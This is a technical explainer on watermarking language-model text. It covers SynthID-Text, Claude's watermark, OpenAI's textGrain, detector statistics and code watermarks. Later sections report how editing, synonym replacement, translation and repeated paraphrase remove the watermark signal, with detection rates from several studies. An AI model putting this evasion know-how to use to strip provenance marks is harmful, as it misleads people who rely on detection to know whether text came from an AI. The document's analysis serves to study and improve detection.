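Before adopting the watermark, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a marked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Dathathri and colleagues compared users' ratings of the answers, about 20 million in all. The marked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

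The test was smaller than the figure of 20 million suggests, because both rates are shares of the feedback Google received, and many users never rate an answer. A thumbs-up also records only general satisfaction. If the watermark made answers slightly less accurate in one subject, the average rates might not show it.

In a smaller but more detailed study, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of questions that ask for simple explanations. The answers came from the instruction-following version of Gemma 7B, and raters judged them on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality. Dathathri and colleagues found no significant difference on any of the five, whether or not they counted ties. They also found no significant difference in perplexity or on standard benchmarks.

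These results are good evidence that SynthID-Text does not make ordinary answers noticeably worse. But they come from models that are more than two years old, and newer models tend to concentrate probability on fewer candidates for each next word.

### Claude's version

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. The company compares it to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are just as unpredictable to the players, but someone who knows pi can tell from a record of the game that the moves came from its digits.

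Anthropic also says the watermark will not make Claude use a word it would not otherwise have considered, such as "nubilous" for "overcast", and the mathematics supports this. A word that the model would never draw cannot enter a tournament, and a single layer can at most double a word's probability. Averaged over all keys, a word with a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen keeps that chance.

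Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reported that the watermark applies to supported models everywhere, not only for users in Europe. Anthropic says it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. Its list of supported models has 19 entries, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, and the watermark also covers text that customers get through Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services.

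Anthropic warns that the watermark may be unreliable in six older models (Opus 3, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) at a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k, but gives no reason. A lower temperature would weaken any watermark of this kind, but a higher one should strengthen it, yet the warning covers every non-default value. The published version of SynthID-Text acts after these settings have changed the probabilities, and it works at any temperature above zero. So the problem probably comes from how Anthropic added the watermark to these older models.

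Anthropic's two pages do not give the number of layers, the exact length of the seeding window or a detection rate, so outsiders cannot tell how closely Claude's watermark matches the version Google tested.

### textGrain and its entropy budget

OpenAI announced textGrain on October 5, 2026, together with a technical report. The report's first author, Xiang Li of the University of Pennsylvania, explained the idea in an interview with 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model continues "The weather today is" with "warm" half the time and "cold" half the time. The watermark raises the probability of "warm" to 70% under half of the keys and lowers it to 30% under the other half. Averaged over all keys, each word still appears half the time.

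But a company uses one key at a time, and under that key the probabilities really have changed. textGrain limits this change by measuring how much entropy remains. A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 70/30 choice has 0.88 bits. The key has therefore used up 12% of the model's freedom at that word. This table extends Li's example to other tilts and gives the signal that a detector would get by counting favoured words:

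| Probability of the favoured word | Entropy left, in bits | Share of entropy used | Standard deviations above chance after 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no mark) | 1.00 | 0% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 3% | 2 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 12% | 4 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 28% | 6 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 53% | 8 |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 10 |

A developer sets the entropy budget, which is the largest share of the entropy that the key may use. With a budget of 12%, the program can tilt an even choice to about 70/30. When the next word is certain, there is no entropy to use, so the program leaves the word alone. Li says that earlier schemes could also preserve some randomness, but their settings did not directly show how much entropy the watermark used.

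The full scheme, as Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee describe it, works on groups of words called blocks. The program uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into blocks, select one of several equally likely columns in a table that has a row for each block, and put a random number in every cell. It then distributes the model's probability over the cells so that each row adds up to the model's own probability for that block and every column receives the same total. Within these limits and the budget, it puts as much probability as it can on the cells with high random numbers. Mathematicians call this kind of allocation problem optimal transport.

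If "warm" and "cold" are in separate blocks and there are two columns, the table for a 70/30 tilt looks like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| cold | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If the key selects column 1, "warm" has 35 of the 50 points, or 70%. If it selects column 2, "warm" has 30%. The program uses ordinary random numbers to draw a block with those probabilities, then draws a word from the block in the model's original proportions. With no budget, every cell would hold 25% and the text would have no watermark. With an unlimited budget, two opposite cells would hold 50% each, and the key alone would determine the word.

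The detector rebuilds the table for each position and looks up the number in the selected column for the observed word's block. It converts this number to a value Y between 0 and 1 and adds up −ln(1 − Y) across positions, as the Gumbel-max detector does. Li's example makes detection look easier than it is, because every key in it favours one of the two words. In textGrain, two rival words sometimes fall into the same block, and the key then can't favour one over the other.

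The method does not depend on the language, but Li warns that settings tuned on English will not carry over directly to Chinese, which has a different vocabulary and statistics. Developers would have to adjust the entropy budget again. Dathathri and colleagues report that SynthID-Text performs consistently across languages.

OpenAI has been more cautious than Anthropic about where it uses its watermark. It doesn't watermark ChatGPT and Codex text by default outside the European Union, although API customers anywhere can turn the watermark on for selected models. OpenAI describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

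### How often the detector finds textGrain

OpenAI reported detecting about 80% of unedited psychology passages at 200 tokens and 95% at 400, with a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo reports that the rates were lower for mathematics, but that OpenAI gave no percentages for it in its text.

If every passage carried an equally strong signal, doubling the length would have raised the detection rate from 80% to about 98%. It rose only to 95%, which suggests that some psychology passages also leave the model little choice of words.

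A false positive rate of 1% is high for many uses. A university that checked 10,000 unmarked essays would wrongly flag about 100 of them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a rough bell-curve calculation from OpenAI's figures gives a detection rate of 53% for 200 tokens and 81% for 400.

OpenAI says that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text, but it published no figures for the comparison.

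### Looking for a better detector

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved in October 2026 that textGrain is harder to detect than the Gumbel-max watermark when the model is very sure of most words. The difference comes from how much a detector can learn from a surprising word. Under the Gumbel-max rule, the model writes a word it gave a probability of 1% only if the word's random number is very close to 1. The highest numbers are 100 times as common for these words as in unmarked text, so a single word can be strong evidence. In textGrain, that ratio can't exceed the number of columns, so with two columns, no score is more than twice as common in marked text as in unmarked text.

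This affects how predictable a text can be before detection fails. Let Δ be the probability that the model writes anything other than its most likely word. For an unedited text of n tokens, the best Gumbel-max detector still works if Δ shrinks almost as fast as 1/n. For textGrain with a fixed number of columns, the limit is 1/√n. At 10,000 tokens, these limits mean that the model departs from its most likely word very roughly once in 10,000 words for Gumbel-max and once in 100 for textGrain.

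A scheme can preserve some randomness without this loss. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee randomised the Gumbel-max rule so that it leaves as much entropy as textGrain and remains detectable in cases where textGrain does not. More columns would also help, but the program would have to solve a larger table for every token. The extra columns would not help OpenAI's detector much, because the added evidence lies in a few very high scores and a simple sum dilutes it.

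Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee therefore propose a detector that counts tokens above several cutoffs. For each cutoff, it compares the share of tokens in the top fraction u with the fraction u expected by chance. It keeps the largest result:

S = max [n · kl(F(u), u) + ln w(u)]

F(u) is the observed share, and kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes with probabilities F(u) and u. The weights w(u) add up to 1 and correct for trying several cutoffs. The detector considers only cutoffs where F(u) is greater than u. It flags the text if S exceeds ln(1/α), where α is the permitted false positive rate. That limit holds for texts of any length.

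By default, textGrain uses a fixed number of columns. In that case, the simple sum works wherever any detector can, so the new detector's only advantage is that its miss rate falls faster as the text gets longer. When the number of columns grows, the new detector also finds watermarks that the sum misses.

The correction makes watermarks harder to detect in short texts. With 200 tokens and a false positive rate of 1%, the new detector uses 12 cutoffs. If the evidence lies at the middle one, the detector flags the text only when at least 123 tokens score in the upper half, while a detector that uses only that cutoff needs 117. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove their results on detection power for increasingly long texts and report no measurements on generated text. OpenAI's sum may therefore still work better for a passage of a few paragraphs.

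### Quality and consistency

Of the three companies, only Google has published sample sizes for its quality tests. Anthropic says its internal tests showed no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. OpenAI reports that it found no practically meaningful loss when it ran its Astra model with the watermark on several benchmarks. Each company had a commercial interest in defending the product it tested, although Anthropic can also point to Google's results for the same family of watermark.

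Keyvan (2026) recounts in *AI text watermarking and quality loss* how John Gruber's attack on Claude's watermark in August 2026 led to an argument about how anyone would define or measure writing quality. *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation Due to LLM Watermarking* warns that simple measures of perplexity and diversity can hide problems. It proposes asking a language model to judge the texts by specific guidelines, and training a classifier to tell marked from unmarked text. If such a classifier succeeded without the key, it would show that the two kinds of text differ systematically, even where readers noticed no difference.

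A watermark might also affect a model's behavior without making its prose worse. Hale (2026), in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable*, reported in September that researchers had found watermarking can change how consistently a model follows its safety rules.

That finding does not contradict the companies' results. User ratings and benchmark scores average over many prompts, and the proofs average over all keys, but a company may run its model under the same key for months. Suppose a model without a watermark follows a rule in 95% of its replies to a borderline request. A fixed key could raise that share for one wording of the request and lower it for another, while the average over many requests stayed at 95%. A thumbs-up rate would not reveal the change. To find it, a developer would need to send the same requests many times with and without the watermark,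 and repeat the comparison under several keys.

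## Predictable text: why a text watermark needs more than one valid answer

A text watermark needs a question with several valid answers, whereas a match test works best on a question with only one. Suppose an owner trains a model to answer "What is the capital of France?" with "Lyon". An independent model would almost always answer "Paris", so "Lyon" is strong evidence of a copy. The same question can't test a text watermark, because an ordinary model writes "Paris" under every key. A request for a poem about Paris has no single right answer to match, but it can test a watermark because the model makes hundreds of small choices that a key can influence.

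This is why OpenAI's detector does worse on mathematics than on psychology. Computer code has the same problem, and several groups have designed watermarks or detectors for it.

### How much signal each word carries

This table applies the formulas for the three main kinds of text watermark to show how far one token raises the detector's score on average, in standard deviations of the score on unmarked text:

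| Choice of next word | Entropy, in bits | Green list (γ = 0.5, δ = 2) | Gumbel-max | Tournament, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word is certain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The columns do not rank the schemes. The green list gets part of its signal by changing the model's probabilities, and the plain Gumbel-max scheme gives the same answer whenever a customer repeats a prompt.

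The average score, measured in standard deviations above chance, grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If one token gives an average score of s, an average of five takes (5/s)² tokens. The three-layer tournament needs about 170 tokens when each is a 50/50 choice, or about 1,140 when each is a 90/10 choice.

Real text contains both free and forced word choices. Suppose half the tokens in an essay are even choices between two words and the rest are certain, while in a computer program only one token in ten is an even choice. With the Gumbel-max scheme, the detector needs 400 tokens of the essay but 10,000 tokens of the program, or about a thousand lines of code. The program has one-fifth as many free choices per token, so the detector needs 25 times as much text.

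Much of that difference comes from noise. A forced token adds no signal, but its random number still adds variation to a plain sum. If the detector could identify the free tokens and ignore the rest, it would need only 100 free tokens in either case, which means 200 tokens of the essay or 1,000 tokens of the program.

Predictable words are common outside code too. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) measured next-token distributions for three open models answering financial questions and completing code. In about 90% of these distributions, one token had a probability of at least one half.

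Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Invisible Entropy* that forced words can also cause false positives. After "import numpy as", both Python programmers and models almost always write "np". The entropy there is just 0.048. If "np" is green at that point, it raises the score of human programs as much as the score of generated ones. Counting each repeated phrase only once reduces this problem, but a program may contain many different stock phrases.

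### A watermark that nobody can notice without the key

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) sets a stricter standard than being distortion-free. A watermark is undetectable if no efficient program without the key can distinguish the marked model from the original, even after sending many prompts of its choosing.

They prove that such a watermark has to leave predictable answers unmarked. Their measure of predictability is the empirical entropy of a particular answer x:

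Hₑ(x) = −log₂ P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that the unmarked model gives exactly that answer. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) describes empirical entropy as the number of random bits needed to draw the answer. An answer with 10 bits of empirical entropy comes up about once in a thousand tries, so someone could send the prompt many thousands of times and notice if a watermark had changed how often the answer appears. Nobody could send the prompt enough times to notice such a change for an answer with 128 bits.

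The average entropy of a model's answers is not enough to decide whether a mark is possible. A model that replies "Yes" 99% of the time and otherwise writes 10,000 random bits averages about 100 bits of entropy per answer, but the "Yes" answers cannot carry a mark.

Christ and colleagues' construction therefore waits until an answer has accumulated enough entropy. It treats text as a string of bits, with about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary the size of GPT-4's, and writes each answer as follows:

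1. The program draws the first bits with ordinary random numbers. After each one, it adds −log₂ of that bit's probability to a running total.
2. When the total reaches a set level λ (lambda), the program stops and takes everything written so far as the seed for this answer.
3. For each later bit, it computes a number u between 0 and 1 from the key, the seed and the bit's position. It writes 1 if u is no larger than the model's probability of a 1, and 0 otherwise.

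An answer that ends before the total reaches λ carries no watermark. Answers that reach λ almost never share a seed, because each seed had a probability of at most 2^−λ. With λ = 128, the chance that any two of a trillion answers share a seed is below 1 in 10^14. Each of these answers therefore gets its own random numbers, and sending the same prompt again gives a new answer.

The detector does not know where the seed ends, so it tries every possible endpoint and scores the text that follows. It adds ln(1/u) for every 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) for every 0. On unmarked text, each bit contributes 1 on average. On marked text, the average is

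1 + ln 2 · H

where H is the entropy of that bit. The signal from each bit is thus exactly proportional to its entropy.

Splitting tokens into bits weakens the signal, though. If the model is choosing between two equally likely words, only one of the 17 bits is free, and the other 16 add noise. The signal per token falls from 0.69 to 0.17 standard deviations, so the detector needs about 885 such choices to average five standard deviations. Christ and colleagues mention that a code with shorter strings for common tokens would reduce the number of bits.

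Their guarantee of detection also requires a lot of text. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) restates the guarantee for a second version of the scheme, which can detect a passage cut from a longer answer. A passage of ℓ bits must contain at least (8/ln 2)·λ·√ℓ bits of empirical entropy. At λ = 128, a passage in which every bit was a fair coin toss would need to be about 128,000 tokens long, and ordinary text would have to be far longer. The proof covers every possible model, so a practical detector might need much less text.

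*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) noted that nobody had validated the scheme in experiments and that generation seemed slow. It proposed applying its central idea to simpler schemes by switching off a green list whenever the preceding few tokens have low entropy. This makes the watermark harder for outsiders to notice, because their tests rely on prompts that leave the model little choice, but it loses some of the signal.

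### Skipping or discounting the forced words

Marking predictable words can also break code, which is a second reason for a green-list watermark to leave them alone. If the code needs "np" and "np" is red, the watermark lowers its probability and raises that of every green alternative, nearly all of which would be wrong.

SWEET (Lee et al., 2024) applies the green list only where the entropy is above a threshold, and its detector counts only those tokens. It changes the generated text less than an ordinary green list does. EWD, from *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (2024), changes only the detector, giving more weight to high-entropy tokens.

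Both detectors must estimate the entropy at each token, which normally requires running the original model on the text. That is slow, and a company that wants others to check texts would have to give them its model. Gu and colleagues replace the model with a small classifier that reads the preceding text and predicts only whether the next token's entropy is high or low. Their method, Invisible Entropy, uses these predictions to decide which tokens to mark and which to count.

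They compared the methods on two collections of Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, using the code model StarCoder. The table shows the share of exercises that the model solved on its first attempt and the detection rate at a false positive rate below 5%:

| Method | HumanEval solved | HumanEval detected | MBPP solved | MBPP detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 33.4% | – | 37.8% | – |
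| Green list on every token | 25.3% | 65.2% | 24.2% | 71.8% |
| SWEET | 30.1% | 78.9% | 32.2% | 53.6% |
| EWD | 29.5% | 78.0% | 29.3% | 67.8% |
| Invisible Entropy | 29.4% | 78.7% | 30.1% | 53.4% |

The ordinary green list reduced the model's correct solutions by about a quarter on HumanEval and by more than a third on MBPP. SWEET and Invisible Entropy recovered over half of that loss on HumanEval and roughly half on MBPP. They also raised the detection rate on HumanEval by more than 13 percentage points.

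On MBPP, however, their detection rates were about 18 points lower than the ordinary green list's, possibly because short programs have too few free tokens left to count. Skipping forced tokens removes noise, but the threshold can also exclude tokens that carry a modest signal.

The EWD row is harder to interpret because Gu and colleagues used different watermark settings for it than for the ordinary green list. The model solved a larger share of the exercises in the EWD row, but EWD is a detector and cannot change how many exercises the model solves. The table therefore does not isolate what EWD's weighting adds.

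The classifier's main advantage is its small size. Invisible Entropy needs 130 million parameters for detection, compared with 15.5 billion for the original StarCoder. When Gu and colleagues estimated the entropy with a one-billion-parameter version of StarCoder instead, SWEET's detection rate on HumanEval fell to 61.5% and EWD's to 74.5%.

Invisible Entropy also picks a separate entropy threshold for each text, based partly on how the green count changes as the threshold moves. Trying several thresholds makes an unmarked text more likely to get a high score by chance, so the p-value from the usual z formula may be too small. A developer would need to check the false positive rate on human-written code.

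### Getting more evidence from each choice

HeavyWater and SimplexWater change how the program chooses words, but both are distortion-free. They use the same kind of table as textGrain, but give every token its own row. The two schemes differ in how they set the scores in the cells.

SimplexWater uses only scores of 0 and 1, taken from an error-correcting code, a set of bit patterns designed to be as different as possible. Any two words therefore have different scores in half of the columns. When "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely, the program can write a word that scores 1 unless both score 0, which happens in a quarter of the columns. The average score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, an increase of half a standard deviation, the same as for Gumbel-max.

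For less balanced choices, scores of 0 and 1 are too limited. Tsur and colleagues analyse random scores for a choice between two words, where the likelier one has probability p. With many columns, the gain in the average score approaches

∫ Q(u) du, with u running from p to 1

Here, a share u of the differences between two random scores falls below Q(u). For a 90/10 choice, the gain depends only on the largest tenth of the differences. If the random scores are 0 or 1, no difference can exceed 1, so the gain is 0.1, or 0.2 standard deviations. Scores from the Gumbel distribution, which reproduce the Gumbel-max scheme, give a gain of 0.25 standard deviations.

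HeavyWater draws its scores from a lognormal distribution, in which most values are ordinary and a few are very large. The program can then use less likely words only in columns where they score exceptionally high. In Tsur and colleagues' calculations, a gamma distribution gave the strongest signal, but in practice HeavyWater detected more marked text with the lognormal.

In tests on code from Llama 2 7B, the paper's schemes replaced a green list, with the random numbers seeded in the same ways as before. The evidence, measured as −log₁₀ of the p-value, rose by up to 250%. In the best case, a text with a p-value of 1 in 100 would reach 1 in 10 million. Most of the paper's other experiments used a counter to give every token a fresh random number, which avoids the repeated patterns that a seeding window produces in real use.

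Both schemes have an optional setting called tilting, which further raises the probability of high-scoring words. Tilting strengthens the signal but also changes the model's average probabilities, as a green list does.

### Marking two tokens at once

*TTMARK* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines neighbouring tokens into pairs and applies an existing distortion-free watermark to each pair as if it were a single token. Any given key changes the text, but every pair keeps its original probability on average over keys. The detector also has to score pairs.

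The gain comes from reducing noise. At low entropy, the signal from one choice is roughly proportional to its entropy h, so T separate tokens give a score of about a·h·√T standard deviations, where a is a constant. Pairing leaves T/2 choices, each with an entropy of about 2h:

(T/2) · a · 2h / √(T/2) = √2 · a · h · √T

The total signal stays the same, but the detector adds up half as many noisy scores, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%. The detector therefore needs half as much text for the same result.

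Chen and colleagues tested the method with three watermarks, including SynthID-Text. These are the SynthID-Text detection rates at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000:

| Test | SynthID-Text | SynthID-Text with TTMark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, web text, 200 tokens | 50.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, web text, 400 tokens | 80.1% | 97.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, book reports, stricter sampling | 8% | 20% |

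The theory fits the web-text results well. On a bell curve, the median p-values for 200 tokens correspond to about 4.3 standard deviations without pairing and 6.1 with it, a gain of 42%.

The stricter sampling in the last row used a temperature of 0.7 and removed unlikely words, which left an average of 1.39 candidates per token. Pairing more than doubled the detection rate, but the detector still missed four in five marked texts.

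To mark a pair, the program needs the probabilities of the second token after every possible first token. TTMark computes them together in one pass through the model. In the Qwen test, generation was slightly faster than with ordinary SynthID-Text, because the program ran the watermarking step only once for every two tokens. The extra work grows with the number of candidates.

Chen and colleagues measured detection on prose, so the gain on code is unknown. Pairing tokens cannot help where both are forced, as in much of a program's fixed syntax, because the pair has no entropy either.

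## What editing and paraphrase do to the signal

Detectors work best on text exactly as the model wrote it. People often edit what they copy, and most edits destroy some of the evidence. How much they destroy depends on how many words change, where the changes fall and how the watermark computes its pattern.

### Which tokens still count after an edit

Most text watermarks compute the pattern at each token from the key and the seeding window. Suppose the model wrote "grey" because it was on the green list, and an editor changes it to "overcast". The editor chose the new word without using the key, so it is green only by chance. The next few tokens also lose their signal, even though they are unedited, because their windows now contain "overcast" instead of "grey" and the detector computes green lists that differ from the ones the model used.

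A token therefore carries evidence only if it and its whole seeding window survive. If the window has h tokens and the editor replaces a share p of all tokens at random, the surviving share of positions is

s = (1 − p)^(h+1)

| Seeding window | 10% of tokens replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one fixed green list) | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 1 token | 81% | 56% | 25% |
| 2 tokens | 73% | 42% | 13% |
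| 4 tokens, as in SynthID-Text | 59% | 24% | 3% |

The lost positions score at the chance rate, like unmarked text, so they add only noise and don't count against the watermark. Li Chen and Kim, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, apply the same reasoning to a scheme that scores pairs of neighbouring words, where the signal left after editing comes from the pairs that nobody changed.

In the green-list example with 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, the detector found 90 green tokens, 40 more than expected by chance, so z was 6.5. If 30% of that excess survives editing, 12 extra green tokens remain and z falls to about 2. An average text edited this heavily needs roughly 830 tokens to reach z = 4, compared with 75 before editing. The required length grows as 1/s², where s is the fraction of the excess that survives. With a four-token window, replacing 10% of the tokens nearly triples the required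 length, and replacing 25% multiplies it by about 18.

Real edits follow patterns that can help or hurt the detector. If someone replaces 20 consecutive tokens out of 200, only those 20 and the four after them are lost, so 88% of positions survive, compared with 59% when the edits are random. Synonym swaps hurt the detector because people replace words that have good alternatives. The model had a real choice at those words, so the key could influence them, and losing a word like "grey" weakens the signal more than losing "the".

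When edits are concentrated in one part of a document, scoring the whole text together weakens the evidence from the unedited part. Suppose someone completely rewrites half of a 400-token text and leaves the other half alone. The untouched half has a z of 6.5 on its own, but the whole text has only 4.6. If the same 200 untouched tokens are in a 2,000-token document, z for the document is 2.1. A detector can search for the stretch with the highest score, as TextSeal's does, but it then needs a higher threshold.

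### textGrain after synonym replacement

OpenAI measured what synonyms do to its own watermark. As 机器之心's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026) explains, textGrain also takes its pattern from the key and the preceding words, so the same arithmetic should roughly apply. The table sets the detection rates that 樊 reports for 400-token texts beside what the survival formula would predict, on a bell curve and with a false positive rate of 1%:

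| Share of words changed to synonyms | Detection rate, OpenAI | Calculated, two-token window | Calculated, four-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | – | – |
| 10% | 66% | 65% | 45% |
| 25% | 17% | 23% | 7% |

OpenAI's figures are close to those calculated for a two-token window. We cannot infer textGrain's real window from this, because signal strength varies between passages and a word may consist of several tokens. But the steep drop is unsurprising, since any watermark of similar strength that depends on a few preceding words should lose most of its detections when a quarter of the words change.

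Rewording whole sentences weakens a watermark's signal more than swapping single words does. Rijo reports that the textGrain signal mostly disappears when someone rewords or translates the text.

### The paraphrase experiments of 2023

Researchers argued about paraphrase in 2023, soon after the first green-list paper, and seemed to reach opposite conclusions. They all used green lists on models that are now obsolete.

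In a follow-up to their original paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked passages while keeping the meaning and approximate length, and offered $100 prizes for the best attempts to remove the watermark. The detector could still find it after reading 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, because people who paraphrase keep more of the original than they realise. Names, technical terms and stock phrases tend to remain, and each run of words left intact carries a little of the signal.

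*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced DIPPER, a paraphrasing model with 11 billion parameters. It rewrites whole paragraphs, and the user can set how much to change the vocabulary and the order of the content. The strongest setting lowered the detection rate of a green-list watermark in 300-token texts from 100% to 57%, at a false positive rate of 1%.

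Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, repeatedly fed the paraphraser's output back into it. After five rounds, the detection rate on texts of about 300 tokens fell from over 99% to about 10%, at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Experiment | Who rewrote the text | Length | False positive rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | People, once | About 800 tokens | 1 in 100,000 | Detectable on average |
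| Krishna and colleagues | A model, once | 300 tokens | 1% | 57% detected |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | A model, five times | About 300 tokens | 1% | About 10% detected |

The first two results are compatible. If the watermark is as strong as the one in the green-list example, which gives an average z of 8 at 300 tokens, a detection rate of 57% means that about 31% of the signal survived the rewrite. With 31% of the signal left, an average text would reach the much stricter threshold of 1 in 100,000 at about 890 tokens, close to the 800 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues found. The experiments used different models and settings, so the match is partly luck. Still, one team could conclude that watermarks survive paraphrase and the other that they don't, even though about the same share of the signal remained in both cases.

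The number of rewrites matters, however. On the same assumptions, a detection rate of 10% after five rounds means that about 13% of the signal remained. An average text would then need about 5,000 tokens to reach the stricter threshold, which is longer than most essays.

The choice of measure also made some results look better than others. For machine paraphrase, Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC stayed above 0.85 at 200 tokens. But if the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.85 that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts would catch only about 19% of marked ones.

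### Newer tests

Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Vaporizer*, generated marked answers to 100 writing prompts and altered them in several ways. One of the schemes they tested uses a single fixed green list, with no seeding window. These are the average results for it:

| Change to the text | Average z | Grammar errors per text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 3.4 |
| Some neighbouring words swapped | 7.31 | 9.5 |
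| Up to 10% of tokens deleted | 6.08 | 5.2 |
| Up to 30% synonyms | 5.46 | 30.9 |
| Translation into French, German or Spanish and back | 6.0 to 6.5 | 2.3 to 3.8 |
| Paraphrase with BART | 4.22 | 1.1 |
| Paraphrase with Pegasus | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Unmarked text, for comparison | −0.52 | 1.4 |

The synonym row agrees well with the survival formula. With no seeding window, replacing 30% of the words should leave 70% of the gap between marked and unmarked text, giving a z of about 5.7. Swapping the order of words should not change the score with a fixed list, since the list doesn't depend on order. The small drop in the swap row may come from the tokenizer, which can split a word differently in a new position.

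The paraphrasing models are several years old and much weaker than current language models, but the stronger one still removed nearly all of the signal. Ng and colleagues report a success rate of just 23% because they count a watermark as removed only when z falls below 0. That standard is very demanding, since many unmarked texts also score above 0. The highest z among the texts that Pegasus rewrote was 3.54, so at the usual threshold of 4 the detector would have missed all of them.

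Pegasus left almost no grammar errors, but its paraphrases lost some of the original meaning. They scored 0.87 against the originals on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts, while the round-trip translations scored 0.95 to 0.96. The translations also kept about three-quarters of the watermark, presumably because translating back restores many of the original words. With a four-token window and changes scattered at random, keeping three-quarters of the tokens would preserve only 24% of the signal. The watermark is much harder to detect in an essay translated once, from English into Spanish, because hardly any of the original tokens remain apart from names and numbers.

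Ng and colleagues count a SynthID-Text watermark as removed when the average tournament score falls below one half, the value expected in unmarked text. By that standard, paraphrasing with Pegasus removed the watermark from 14% of texts, and round-trip translation removed it from only 2% to 3%. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) reports that detection accuracy drops sharply even after light paraphrasing or translation. These results can both be true because a rewritten text can score slightly above one half and still be far below the threshold a tester would use.

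Ng and colleagues also conclude that SynthID-Text takes heavier rewriting to remove than the fixed green list, but the survival formula predicts the reverse. Their evidence is a difference between 14 and 23 texts out of 100, which could easily be chance. With the fixed list, unmarked text also already scored below zero on average, which makes that threshold easier to reach.

#### A detector for rewritten text

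Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026), in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, tried to improve the detector without changing the watermark. They watermarked text from Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, two small open models from 2024, using a green list with a one-token window and δ = 1.5. Three small models, one of which had also generated text, then paraphrased each text up to eight times.

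One detector slides a window along the text and records how the green tokens are distributed, using measures such as the highest and lowest local z-scores and the longest runs of green tokens. It then has a model paraphrase the text further and measures how much each local z-score changes from one version to the next. Unmarked text has no watermark signal to lose, so its scores vary differently from those of marked text. A trained classifier combines these measurements to decide whether the text is watermarked.

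After eight rounds, this detector reached an AUC of 91.2% on texts of 1,500 tokens, or about 1,100 words. When the model, the paraphraser and the kind of text all differed from those in training, the AUC stayed above 87.8%. So with texts of this length, a detector can recover evidence that a simple count of green tokens misses. But under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a detector with an AUC of 91.2% would catch only about a third of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. Because the detector is a trained classifier, a developer has to measure its false positive rate on samples, as with a style detector.

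Mansouri and colleagues also tested detectors that look for style or other learned features. The detectors' AUC fell from 91–96% on the original texts to 41–44% after eight rounds of paraphrasing, which is worse than guessing. Part of this drop may come from the design of the test, since the human texts went through the same paraphrasers. It would be reasonable for a style detector to flag human writing that a language model had rewritten eight times.

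### Whether a rewriter can always remove a watermark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that no watermark can survive every attack. They call a watermark strong if removing it without the key always makes the text noticeably worse, and prove that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions. A better scheme might still survive all of the attacks described above.

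The argument starts from the set of all good answers to a prompt, where two answers are neighbours if a small change turns one into the other. The rewriter starts with the marked answer and makes small random changes, keeping each one only if the result is still good. This is a random walk through the good answers, and after enough steps the answer it reaches no longer depends on the one it started from.

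The watermark is a statistical link between the key and the text that the model wrote. Once the final text is independent of the starting text, it is independent of the key as well. So

P(the detector flags the final text) ≤ α + ε

Here α is the false positive rate and ε measures how much the walk's outcome still depends on its starting point. A detector that did better would have to flag texts unrelated to the key at a rate above α.

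In a simple case, repeated random rewriting quickly removes most of the original text's influence on the word choices. Suppose an answer has 200 places where either of two words works equally well, and the rewriter repeatedly picks a place at random and redraws its word. After 200 draws, 37% of the places are still untouched, and after 600, about 5% are.

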